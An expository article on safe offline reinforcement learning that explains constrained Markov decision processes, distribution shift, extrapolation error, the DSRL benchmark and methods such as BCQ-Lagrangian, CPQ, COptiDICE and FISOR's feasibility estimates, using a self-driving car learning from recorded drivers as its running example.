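# Learning safe policies from fixed datasets: feasibility estimates, generative policies, causal representations and where they fail

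## What does it mean to learn a safe policy from a fixed dataset?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot or a car, from numerical scores for the results of its actions. The program usually learns by trial and error, repeatedly acting, observing the result and adjusting itself. In offline reinforcement learning, it instead trains only on a fixed set of records of how someone else acted, and takes control only after training has ended. Safe offline reinforcement learning also requires the trained controller to avoid states its designers have marked as dangerous.

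People want to learn policies from fixed datasets because trial and error can hurt someone, and many of the fields where that is a risk already have records to learn from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that set much of the field's vocabulary, gives the example of medicine. Clinicians hesitate to let even a fully trained program treat a patient and would not allow a partly trained one to, but hospitals hold long histories of what physicians did and how their patients fared. Driving is a similar case. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues more broadly that unrestricted trial and error is infeasible, costly or dangerous for most real-world problems. Training from records avoids the risk of a partly trained controller acting, since only the final one is ever used. But nobody has seen that controller act before it is put to use,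 and the learning that might have corrected its mistakes is over.

### A car and its logs

Suppose a company has recordings of several thousand human drivers and wants to use them to train a self-driving car without putting an unfinished controller on the road. It cuts each recording into short time steps. Each step has a *state* $s$ (the car's speed, its position in the lane and its distances to the vehicles around it), an *action* $a$ (the steering angle and the pressure on the accelerator or brake), a next state $s'$, and a *reward* $r$, which is a number the designers assign to what happened, such as the metres gained along the route.

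A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for acting, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. A run of states and actions from start to finish is a trajectory, or episode, and its total reward is the *return*. Most methods discount the return by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ a little below 1. The *value function* $V_r^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and $Q_r^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the car first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. If these values were known accurately, a good policy could just pick the action with the highest $Q_r^\pi(s,a)$, but the company has to estimate them from the logs.

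Mathematicians call this set-up a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the rewards, a distribution of starting states and a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

The policy that produced the logs is called the *behaviour policy*, $\pi_\beta$. In the example it is a mixture, since some of the drivers are timid and others tailgate, and nobody has it written down. Its *support* is the set of state-action pairs that it could have produced with positive probability, which includes easing off the accelerator on a motorway but not full steering lock at 120 km/h. The support is wider than the logs, which are only a finite sample of what these drivers would do. For example, a driver might well have swerved around a fallen ladder,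 but the logs may contain no such swerve.

### The constrained problem

Nothing so far mentions safety. The standard way to bring it in is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a second signal, the cost $c$. Cost is positive when the car violates a safety constraint and zero otherwise. A *cost limit* $l$ then caps the total cost that a policy may run up on average. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, write the problem that most offline methods try to solve as

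$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_s\left[V_r^\pi(s)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_s\left[V_c^\pi(s)\right] \le l, \qquad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon .$$

$V_c^\pi(s)$ is the expected total cost from state $s$ onwards, defined in the same way as the value function for reward. So the car should get as far as it can while keeping its expected total cost at or below $l$.

The last condition comes from the offline setting. $D$ is a divergence, a measure of how differently two policies act. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\left(\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_\beta(a \mid s)\right)$ over the actions $\pi$ picks. If $\pi$ gives any probability to actions the drivers would never take, the denominator is zero for those actions and the divergence is infinite. In theory, any finite $\epsilon$ therefore keeps the policy inside the support, but in practice $\pi_\beta$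 is unknown and the program works with samples from it.

This formulation has changed little in three years. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from maximizing expected return under a limit on expected cost. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes the same limit, combined with the divergence bound, as the established, expectation-based approach. A common solution is to turn the cost limit into a penalty. The training algorithm subtracts $\lambda(V_c^\pi - l)$ from the return and raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the policy is over the limit.

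Some papers discount the cost and others add it up undiscounted, and over a long drive the two totals can differ greatly. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than one per cent of a collision at the start.

### Soft and hard constraints

A limit on expected cost is a *soft constraint*, because it permits some violations. Suppose the limit is 10 per trip. One policy speeds slightly on every trip and incurs a cost of 10 each time. Another drives nine trips without fault and on the tenth does something that incurs a cost of 100. Both average 10, so both satisfy the constraint, even though most passengers would prefer one to the other. The average also runs over starting states, so very safe motorway driving can offset bad driving at junctions.

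Under a *hard constraint*, the car must never visit a state that breaks the rule. Zheng and colleagues express this with a violation function $h(s)$, which is positive when a state breaks the rule and zero or negative when it does not. For a minimum following distance, $h$ could be the required gap minus the actual gap. The hard constraint is then $h(s_t) \le 0$ at every step $t$. The cost is $c(s) = \max(h(s), 0)$, so it records how badly the car broke the rule but not how close it came to breaking it. Zheng and colleagues class any cap on cost above zero as a soft constraint, even if it applies to every single step.

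Setting $l = 0$ in principle turns the soft constraint into the hard one, because cost is never negative and so an average of zero means there are no violations. But a learned estimate of future cost will almost never be exactly zero, even for a perfectly safe state, so a program that requires zero rejects nearly everything.

Another problem is that violations are unavoidable from some states, even with perfect estimates. A car doing 120 km/h ten metres behind a stationary lorry will hit it whatever the policy does. Such states are infeasible. A *feasible state* is one from which at least one policy can avoid every future violation, and the *feasible region* is the set of all such states. We can reasonably impose a hard constraint only inside that region. Outside it, the most we can ask is that the car do as little damage as possible.

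### Three kinds of distribution shift

If the car did exactly what the drivers did, on the same roads, the logs would be a fairly good guide to what it would encounter. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data and what the policy encounters when it runs. There are three kinds, which need different remedies.

The policy may choose actions that differ from those in the data. For example, the recorded drivers at a busy junction might wait for a six-second gap, while the trained policy pulls out into a three-second gap because it estimates that waiting longer wastes time. Some departures like this are the reason to train a policy, since a company satisfied with the drivers' performance could simply copy them. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the driver had pulled out. The recordings don't contain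 the answer, so the policy relies on an estimate, which can be badly wrong (researchers call this extrapolation error).

Actions that differ from the recorded drivers' lead to different states. Once the car has pulled out, it is in the middle of the junction with a van closing fast, a situation none of those drivers were ever in. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* treats entering such unrecorded states as unavoidable for any policy that improves on the behaviour policy. Errors can also build up over a drive, as *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises. An action outside the data leads to a state where the value estimates are unreliable, the policy uses those estimates to choose its next action, and no later training corrects the error.

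Levine and colleagues give a bound that shows how steeply mistakes can build up, even in an easier version of the problem where every recorded state comes with the correct action and the program only has to copy it. If the program's error rate is $e$ on states like those in the logs, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes over an episode of $H$ steps grows as $H^2 e$. If the program could also visit states of its own and get the correct actions for them, the bound would grow only as $He$. With one error per thousand actions and an episode of a thousand steps, the bound is about one mistake per episode when the program can visit its own states. From logs alone it is a thousand, which guarantees nothing because the episode has only a thousand steps. The bound is so much larger because one mistake can carry the car somewhere unfamiliar, where the error rate measured on the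 logs no longer applies, and the program may keep making mistakes for the rest of the drive. Levine and colleagues offer this worst-case result as a warning, since it concerns imitation rather than reinforcement learning proper.

Most research has focused on unfamiliar actions. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* that unfamiliar states met after deployment have had too little attention. They train a policy to steer back from such states towards good ones that the data cover.

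Finally, the environment itself may differ from the one recorded. If the drivers made their logs in a dry summer and the car runs in snow, or in a city where people signal less, $T$ has changed. A tight divergence bound limits the shift in actions and, through it, the shift in states, but it doesn't limit the change in $T$, because $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$ compares two ways of choosing actions and contains no term for what those actions do. A car that copies its drivers perfectly can still slide off an icy bend. The remedies do overlap a little. Mao and colleagues report that their correction towards familiar states also made policies more robust when they perturbed the environment.

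### The DSRL benchmark

Most researchers now compare methods using the shared data and scoring in DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning). *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced it with 38 tasks and over 75,000 recorded trajectories, all from three suites of simulated environments.

| Suite | Simulator | Tasks | Steps per episode | Trajectories | Highest total cost in a trajectory, by task |
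|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | Mujoco | 21 | 500 to 1,000 | about 51,700 | 100 to 400 |
| BulletSafetyGym | PyBullet | 8 | 100 to 500 | about 15,000 | 40 to 200 |
| MetaDrive | Panda3D | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 50 to 85 |

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) summarises the SafetyGymnasium tasks, in which a simple point or car robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards. Five further tasks set a speed limit for walking, hopping or swimming robots. BulletSafetyGym has balls, cars, drones and four-legged "ants" that run or circle, mostly in shorter episodes. MetaDrive, a simulated version of the running example, describes each state with 261 numbers, and the car incurs a cost when it collides, leaves the road or drives too fast. Its nine tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with three densities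 of traffic.

Each dataset lists observations, actions, next observations, rewards and costs, with markers for where an episode ends. For most tasks, Liu and colleagues trained various online safe-learning algorithms in the simulators, changed the cost limit during training and kept the trajectories. In MetaDrive, the recorded cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard rule for keeping distance in traffic, at varying levels of aggressiveness. They then removed some of the trajectories where many had similar total reward and cost. The datasets deliberately include a variety of safe and unsafe behaviour, and the riskier trajectories often earn more reward. A real fleet's logs would presumably look different, with many uneventful trips and very few crashes. The tests also run in the simulators that produced the data, so a standard DSRL score measures how well a policy handles shifts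 in actions and states but hardly measures how well it handles a changed environment. Liu and colleagues say that better metrics should capture environmental changes, among other things.

DSRL reports two numbers per task. For a policy with average return $R_\pi$ and average total cost $C_\pi$ per episode, they are

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi + \delta}{l + \delta}.$$

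The terms $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns in the recorded data for the task, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero when the cost limit is zero. Liu and colleagues print the first formula with a factor of 100, but their tables use a scale on which 1 matches the best recorded return. That return may have come from a trajectory that exceeded the cost limit, so a safe policy may be unable to reach 1. A policy counts as safe on a task when its normalised cost is at most 1. The costs in $C_\pi$ are summed without discounting.

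Normalised cost is the average cost per episode divided by the cost limit. Zheng and colleagues set the limit at 10 for CarPush2, a SafetyGymnasium task with 1,000-step episodes, and their method, FISOR, has a normalised cost of 0.89. Its average cost is therefore 8.9 per episode, which is safe under the benchmark's rule but does not satisfy a hard constraint.

The choice of limit alone can determine whether a method counts as safe. On CarPush2, behaviour cloning (plain imitation of all the recorded actions) scores 0.90 in Liu and colleagues' results, which average over limits of 20, 40 and 80, and so counts as safe. In Zheng and colleagues' results, which use a limit of 10, it scores 3.89 and counts as unsafe. Behaviour cloning does not use the limit, and the raw costs behind the two scores are fairly close, working out to roughly 31 and 39 units per episode.

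## Why can a fixed dataset not settle what is safe?

A policy that improves on the recorded drivers has to take some actions that they didn't, and the logs contain no results for those actions. The training program estimates those results instead, but it uses the estimates in a way that gives the wrong estimates the most influence.

### Searching for the safest action finds the biggest mistake

Most methods learn values by *bootstrapping*, which means that they build the estimate for one step out of the estimate for the next. In Q-learning, the standard version, the program takes a recorded step $(s,a,r,s')$ and updates its estimate like this:

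$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_r(s',a').$$

The logs supply $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but not $a'$, because the maximum runs over every possible action in the next state, including ones that no driver took there. The learned estimate $Q_r$, called a *critic*, is usually a neural network that returns a number for any action. For an unfamiliar action, training has not tied that number to what would really happen.

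*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) traces extrapolation error to several causes. The logs may contain nothing like the action, or too few examples to estimate its risk. If a car overtaking on a blind bend meets an oncoming car 5 per cent of the time, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten recorded overtakes include no such meeting, and the program would then estimate the risk as zero. Training also weights each situation by how often it occurs in the logs, so a critic can be accurate on the open motorway but inaccurate at the junctions where the new policy runs into danger.

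Errors like these can go in either direction. They would do limited harm if the program evaluated one action picked at random, but they do more when it searches for the action with the lowest estimated hazard. A *hazard critic* $Q_h(s,a)$ is a learned estimate of the worst future violation after an action, where a positive value means that the car will break the rule and a value of zero or less means that it won't. Suppose that ten actions are available in some state, none of them in the logs, and that each has a true hazard of 0.5, so all ten are unsafe. The critic's estimates are right on average, but they have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the ten estimates is then $0.5 - 1.54 = -1.04$ on average, which makes the state appear safe by a wide margin.

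| Unseen actions compared | Average lowest estimate | Chance that at least one looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 31% |
| 3 | −0.35 | 67% |
| 10 | −1.04 | 97.5% |
| 100 | −2.01 | over 99.9% |

The chosen action has a true hazard of 0.5 in every row, so adding options lowers only its estimated hazard. In a real critic, similar actions get similar errors, so a hundred slightly different steering angles may amount to only a few independent draws. If the errors have a standard deviation below about 0.32, the lowest of ten estimates stays positive on average. But the company can't measure the critic's error on actions that nobody took.

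Reward estimates also mislead the policy, but in the opposite direction, because choosing the action with the highest estimated reward favors overestimates. A policy that seeks high reward at low cost therefore tends to choose actions whose reward the critics overestimate and whose cost they underestimate.

The errors also spread. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, write $\zeta_k(s,a)$ for the total error after round $k$ of updates and $\delta_k(s,a)$ for the new error that the round adds, and show that

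$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

If every round adds an error of $\delta$, the total error can approach $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. A state with plentiful data can have an inaccurate value estimate because it leads to a state with little data.

Trial and error would expose an overrated action as soon as the program tried it, but an offline program never gets that result.

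Fujimoto and colleagues measured the effect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm that pairs a critic with a separate policy network, on three kinds of data: a million varied steps saved from a noisy training run, a million steps from an expert, and the steps that a second DDPG agent was collecting as it trained. In every case the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The third case is the strongest evidence, because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same steps and the only difference was which agent had chosen the actions. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon learned to take actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged.

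More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues trained another standard algorithm on expert data from a simulated running robot and found that its returns were negative while its value estimates were enormous. Adding samples did not close the gap between them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that on Atari games, the algorithms of the time also did worse than the policy that produced their data. All of these experiments measured reward, but a cost critic learns by the same kind of update, so there is little reason to expect it to avoid the problem.

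### Two worlds with the same logs

Better algorithms can reduce extrapolation error, but no algorithm can tell from the data alone whether an action nobody tried is safe. Suppose a ladder has fallen in the lane. Every recorded driver who met one braked and waited, which earns a reward of 1, rather than swerving onto the grass verge. In world A the verge is firm, so swerving is safe and earns 10. In world B the grass hides a ditch, and a car that swerves crashes. The two worlds are otherwise identical.

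Since nobody swerved, both worlds produce the same logs with the same probabilities. The trained policy depends only on the logs (and perhaps on random numbers in the training program), so it swerves with the same probability $p$ in both. Its expected reward in world A is $1 + 9p$. Getting within 10 per cent of the best possible reward there requires $p$ to be at least 8/9, which means crashing about 89 per cent of the time or more in world B. If we cap the crash rate in world B at 1 per cent, the reward in world A can't exceed 1.09 out of a possible 10. No value of $p$ is both safe in world B and near-optimal in world A, and more data from the same drivers would not change this.

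The company can only choose between possibilities that fit the logs equally well by using something from outside the logs, such as a map of the ditches or an assumption that similar actions have similar results. If it uses a neural network, it implicitly makes an assumption of this kind, which nobody has checked for grass verges.

In this example, the cautious choice is available because waiting is safe in both worlds. But if the road were icy and every recorded driver who braked had slid into the ladder, the verge might be the only way out. The state would then be feasible in world A, where one policy avoids the collision, and infeasible in world B, so we cannot determine the feasible region from the logs either. In a deterministic environment, one recorded drive that continues from a state without any violation proves that the state was feasible, but no number of recorded crashes proves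 that a state is infeasible while some action remains untried. If outcomes depend partly on chance, even a successful drive is not proof, because it may have been lucky.

The argument assumes that the recorded outcomes show the effects of the recorded actions, which may not hold. Shao (2025) points out in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that variables missing from the dataset may have influenced both the actions and their outcomes.

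### What coverage can guarantee

Logs can determine the value of a policy that stays inside the data. Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy *batch-constrained* if every state-action pair it reaches is in the logs. They prove that in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, the logs give a policy's value without extrapolation error, for any reward function, exactly when the policy is batch-constrained. Because the theorem covers any reward function, it also applies to cost. They also show that if the logs are *coherent*, a version of Q-learning restricted to recorded actions finds the best batch-constrained policy, which does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. Logs are coherent if every recorded next state also appears as a state in which an action was taken, unless the episode ended there.

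These conditions are hard to meet. In a random environment, exact evaluation requires the logged frequencies to match the true probabilities, which may take infinitely many samples. A car whose state consists of 261 numbers will almost never be in exactly the same state twice, so a strictly batch-constrained policy could do little more than replay a recorded drive.

Theory for larger problems replaces the demand that every pair be in the logs with a ratio called a *concentrability coefficient*. Kumar and colleagues consider a set $\Pi$ of policies that the program may use in its updates. For each number of steps $k$, they take $c(k)$ to be the largest factor by which policies from $\Pi$ can make any state more likely than it is in the data. The coefficient $C(\Pi)$ is a weighted average of these factors. It is 1 if $\Pi$ contains only the policy that produced the data, and infinite if some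 policy in $\Pi$ can reach a state that the data never contain. Their main result bounds the gap between the value of the learned policy and the best possible value. In the limit of many updates, the average gap over starting states is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\delta(s,a)]\Big] + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right].$$

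Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the data, $\delta$ bounds the error of a single update, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ measures the loss that arises because the best policy may lie outside $\Pi$. Allowing more policies lowers $\alpha(\Pi)$ but raises $C(\Pi)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the single-update error is multiplied by 9,900 and then by $C(\Pi)$, while $\alpha(\Pi)$ is multiplied by 100.

Kumar and colleagues recommend allowing any policy that avoids actions with a probability below some threshold $\varepsilon$ under the behaviour policy. Such a policy keeps to the support but may choose freely within it, so it need not match the drivers' probabilities. If the drivers acted almost at random, a policy that matched them would also act almost at random, whereas one that only kept to the support could pick the best action each time. Kumar and colleagues bound the coefficient for this set too, but the bound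 depends on how rare the least common state that the policies can reach is in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a rarest state that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, the coefficient could be about 89,000 times that of the behaviour policy. It may be far smaller in practice, but a guarantee that includes such a large factor is not useful.

Two lower bounds show that good coverage is not enough on its own. *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) assumes that the true value of every policy is a weighted sum of known features, and that the data vary well in every direction of those features. Even so, in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon to get a useful estimate of one policy's value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers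 for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) assumes a bounded concentrability coefficient and a family of candidate functions that includes the true value function. It proves that for some problems the number of samples required still grows with the number of states, or else exponentially in other quantities. Both results are worst cases in specially constructed environments, and real driving problems may be easier. But a proof for an offline method has to assume something more, such as a family of functions that also contains the result of every update.

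Results for learning under constraints rest on similar assumptions. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, assume that the data contain every state-action pair with positive probability, which for driving would include swerving onto the verge. Zheng and colleagues assume that the learned policy visits no state more than a constant factor more often than the data do. They list this among the likely reasons why FISOR does not reach zero violations in every task, and describe keeping a policy within the data's coverage as a longstanding challenge. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rely on a different assumption. They study how penalties from learned critics improve safety and reward in stylised constrained problems that are nearly deterministic. As in Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem, this helps because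 a single recorded transition then shows nearly everything about what an action does. Traffic is not nearly deterministic, because other drivers react differently each time.

### BCQ-Lagrangian

Early methods for safe offline learning combined a technique for staying near the data with a cost limit. The most direct combination is BCQ-Lagrangian, which Xu, Zhan and Zhu built as a comparison for their own method in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). It starts from Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), the practical algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues derived from their theory. BCQ trains a generative model on the logs to produce actions like those the drivers took in similar states. In each state it draws $n$ such actions, adjusts each by at most $\Phi$, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$ it roughly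 copies the drivers. As both grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning and again searches over unfamiliar actions.

BCQ-Lagrangian adds a cost critic $Q_c$, which estimates total future cost, and the multiplier $\lambda$ from the constrained problem. In outline, it solves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\left[Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\left(Q_c(s,a) - l\right)\right],$$

with $\pi$ choosing only among BCQ's candidates.

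Its typical problem is that the policy, the critics and the multiplier all train at once. Suppose the estimated cost is 14 against a limit of 10. The multiplier rises, the policy takes fewer risks and the estimate drops to 6. The multiplier then falls and the policy takes more risks again. Meanwhile, the critics are estimating the value of a policy that has already changed. Xu and colleagues found that this produced zigzagging learning curves on simulated robots with a limit on joint torque. BEAR-Lagrangian, a similar method built on Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, did worse. It needs a second multiplier for the distance from the data, and the two multipliers rose alternately until the penalties outweighed the reward.

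Liu and colleagues implement BCQ-Lagrangian with a PID controller, a standard engineering device, to adjust the multiplier $\lambda$. The controller responds to the present violation, its accumulated total and its rate of change, and it can damp the swings. But it uses only the estimated cost, so if extrapolation error makes $Q_c$ too low, $\lambda$ falls when it should rise, even with damping.

### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

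Xu and colleagues also argue that the cost limit and the requirement to stay near the data can conflict. Suppose half the drivers incur a cost of 2 per trip and the other half 40. A policy that matches the mixture averages about 21, which breaks a limit of 10. Deleting the reckless drivers' trips brings the cost under the limit, but it also discards harmless, efficient manoeuvres that only those drivers made. Ideally, the program would combine the good parts of both groups' trips.

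Their method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the divergence bound and treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. It trains the cost critic with

$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{logs}}\big[(Q_c(s,a) - y)^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,\tilde a)\big], \qquad y = c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a').$$

The first term is the usual fit to the logs, where the target $y$ is the recorded cost plus the discounted estimate for $a'$, the action that the current policy picks in the next state. The second term pushes up the estimated cost of actions from $\nu$. To find these, CPQ samples actions from the current policy and uses a generative model of the logs to flag the unfamiliar ones. Xu and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ so that the estimates for flagged actions rise to about one and a half times the limit. The reward critic then ignores any next action whose estimated cost is over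 the limit:

$$Q_r(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} r + \gamma\,Q_r(s',a') & \text{if } Q_c(s',a') \le l, \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy maximises $Q_r$ with the same filter, so CPQ needs no multiplier on cost in the policy's objective. In effect, CPQ treats every untried action as unsafe, which is a sensible default if crashes are much worse than delays.

Inflating the values of unfamiliar actions means the cost critic no longer estimates cost, and Xu and colleagues call it "distorted". The inflated values spill over to familiar actions near the edge of the data, and the detector sometimes flags familiar actions by mistake. The policy's cost can therefore end up well below the limit, giving up reward unnecessarily. Xu and colleagues switched to the filter because this critic worked poorly in an ordinary multiplier scheme, but Zheng and colleagues find that the filter can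 lead to very low returns. The filter also relies on Xu and colleagues' assumption that rewards are never negative, because it replaces the value of a forbidden action with zero. If ordinary driving had a negative value, the forbidden action would look better.

CPQ's theorem gives two limited guarantees. It bounds the estimated cost at recorded states by $l$, and it bounds the gap between the estimated reward value and that of the best safe policy learnable from the data. The first bound concerns the distorted critic's own output, so it does not limit the cost the car will incur on the road. The second contains the factor $4\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is almost four million at $\gamma = 0.99$. The supporting result about raising the cost of unfamiliar actions assumes that the behaviour policy takes those actions with some positive probability, so it does not cover a swerve that no driver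 would ever make.

### COptiDICE

Lee and colleagues avoid the coupled training of critics and policy by optimising something else. COptiDICE works with the *stationary distribution* $d(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. Total reward and total cost are both simple averages over this distribution, so the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_{d \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\left[r(s,a)\right] - \alpha D_f(d \,\|\, d^{D}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\left[c(s,a)\right] \le \hat{c}.$$

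Here $d^{D}$ is the distribution of the data, $D_f$ is a divergence that penalises distance from it, and $\hat{c}$ is the cost limit on the matching scale. Further equations ensure that $d$ is physically possible by requiring the time spent in each state to equal the flow into it from earlier states and from the start. In principle, this is a single convex problem with one best value.

The program represents $d$ by the visitation ratio $w(s,a) = d(s,a)/d^{D}(s,a)$, which acts as a weight on each recorded step. If tailgating takes up 2 per cent of the logs and its weight is 0.5, the new policy should tailgate 1 per cent of the time. The expected cost is the weighted average of the recorded costs. The program obtains a policy that a car can run by imitating the recorded actions in proportion to their weights, which is called *weighted behaviour cloning*.

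Errors in the ratios matter more for cost than for reward, because a program can choose the better of two actions just by ranking them correctly, but it needs the actual cost to meet a limit of 10. Lee and colleagues found that a limit on the plain estimate can lead to severe violations once the policy runs. COptiDICE therefore limits a pessimistic estimate. It searches for the reweighting of the logs that makes the policy's cost look highest, within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original data, and requires that cost to stay within the limit. This guards against an unlucky sample of recorded steps, but it doesn't help with the grass verge, because reweighting the logs can't put weight on a step that isn't in them.

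The ratios are also hard to estimate stably. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems. First, the training objective applies a convex function to an average over possible next states, but each recorded step shows only one next state. Applying the function before averaging gives a different answer, so the estimate is biased whenever the environment is random. For example, if the outcome is $+10$ or $-10$ with equal probability, the square of the average is 0 and the average of the squares is 100. Second, the weights for every action in a recorded state can fall to zero. The policy then learns nothing about what to do in that state, although the logs contain examples.

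Later researchers stabilised training with a *semi-gradient* version, which ignores part of the derivative when updating the estimates. Kim and colleagues show that the weights then become ratios of action probabilities, $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$, and no longer reflect how often the new policy visits each state. This is harmless for imitation but makes the cost estimate wrong. If the new policy pulls out into small gaps, it will often be in the middle of a junction with a van approaching. The recorded drivers were rarely in that state, and the faulty estimate uses their frequency instead of the new policy's. Kim and colleagues report that a constrained method built this way completely fails to satisfy its limit.

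Their remedy, CORSDICE, solves a second problem to recover how often the policy visits each state, then multiplies the two ratios to get a valid cost estimate. They also prove that modifying its training objective to remove the bias from single samples leaves the optimum unchanged. But CORSDICE still reweights recorded states, so it can't assign a cost to states missing from the logs.

### When a tighter limit raises the cost

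If a method's estimates were accurate, lowering the cost limit would not raise the policy's cost. Zheng and colleagues tested this by training several soft-constraint methods with three limits in each of three environments. Most methods were highly sensitive to the limit, and in some cases a lower limit led to a higher final cost.

Unstable training may explain some of this, but the ten unsafe actions suggest another likely cause. A tighter limit puts more weight on the cost critic, which pushes the policy further toward actions with a low estimated cost. Where the critic is unreliable, these are disproportionately actions whose cost it underestimates, so tightening the limit beyond some point may make the car less safe.

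The evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that CPQ performed well when they varied the cost limit, and they suggest adjusting the limit afterwards to obtain policies with different safety requirements. Their test was easier in some ways. The cost was the torque applied to the robot's joints, which varies smoothly and gives the critic a signal at every step, and half the data came from a policy trained to respect the limit. Collisions are rarer and more abrupt. However, Zheng and colleagues' evidence comes from only three environments, and they were comparing other people's methods with their own, which has no cost limit to set.

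An engineer with a simulator could train a policy at each of several limits, run them all and keep the best. A company with only logs can't do this, because it won't know how unsafe each policy really is until the car is on the road.

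## How can recorded data show which states can still be kept safe?

BCQ-Lagrangian, CPQ and COptiDICE all estimate the total cost a policy will incur and compare it with a limit. FISOR, by Zheng and colleagues, instead estimates whether the car can still avoid every violation from its current state. If this were known for every state, a program would not need a cost limit. It could pursue reward freely as long as each action kept the car inside the feasible region.

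### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Control engineers have long computed feasible regions with a technique called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It uses the violation function $h(s)$, which is positive only when a state breaks the rule. The hazard of a policy is the highest value that $h$ reaches along the way, so one bad moment counts in full and a thousand good ones can't offset it. The *feasible value function* is the lowest hazard that any policy can achieve from a state:

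$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

$Q_h^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the car must take action $a$ first and can then act as safely as possible. $V_h^*$ is positive for the speeding car ten metres behind a stationary lorry. It is negative two hundred metres back, because the car can brake in time to keep $h$ below zero throughout. If the environment is deterministic, a state is feasible exactly when $V_h^*(s) \le 0$, and an action leaves a safe way to continue exactly when $Q_h^*(s,a) \le 0$.

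In principle, future cost identifies the same region, but a state qualifies only if its future cost is exactly zero, and a learned estimate almost never is. The hazard test tolerates some error because $h$ can be negative. Suppose a network's estimates are 0.05 too high. A clear stretch of motorway then gets an estimated cost of 0.05 and fails the cost test. If $h = -1$ in safe states, the same error gives an estimated hazard of $-0.95$, which still passes the hazard test.

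Zheng and colleagues compared the two on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting either of two hazards. Half of their 100,000 recorded steps came from a trained controller and half from a random one. To find the true feasible region, they simulated the safest manoeuvre from each state, which was to brake and turn away as hard as possible. The region learned from hazard closely matched the true one, but the region learned from cost was far too small, even though they relaxed the requirement from zero to 0.001.

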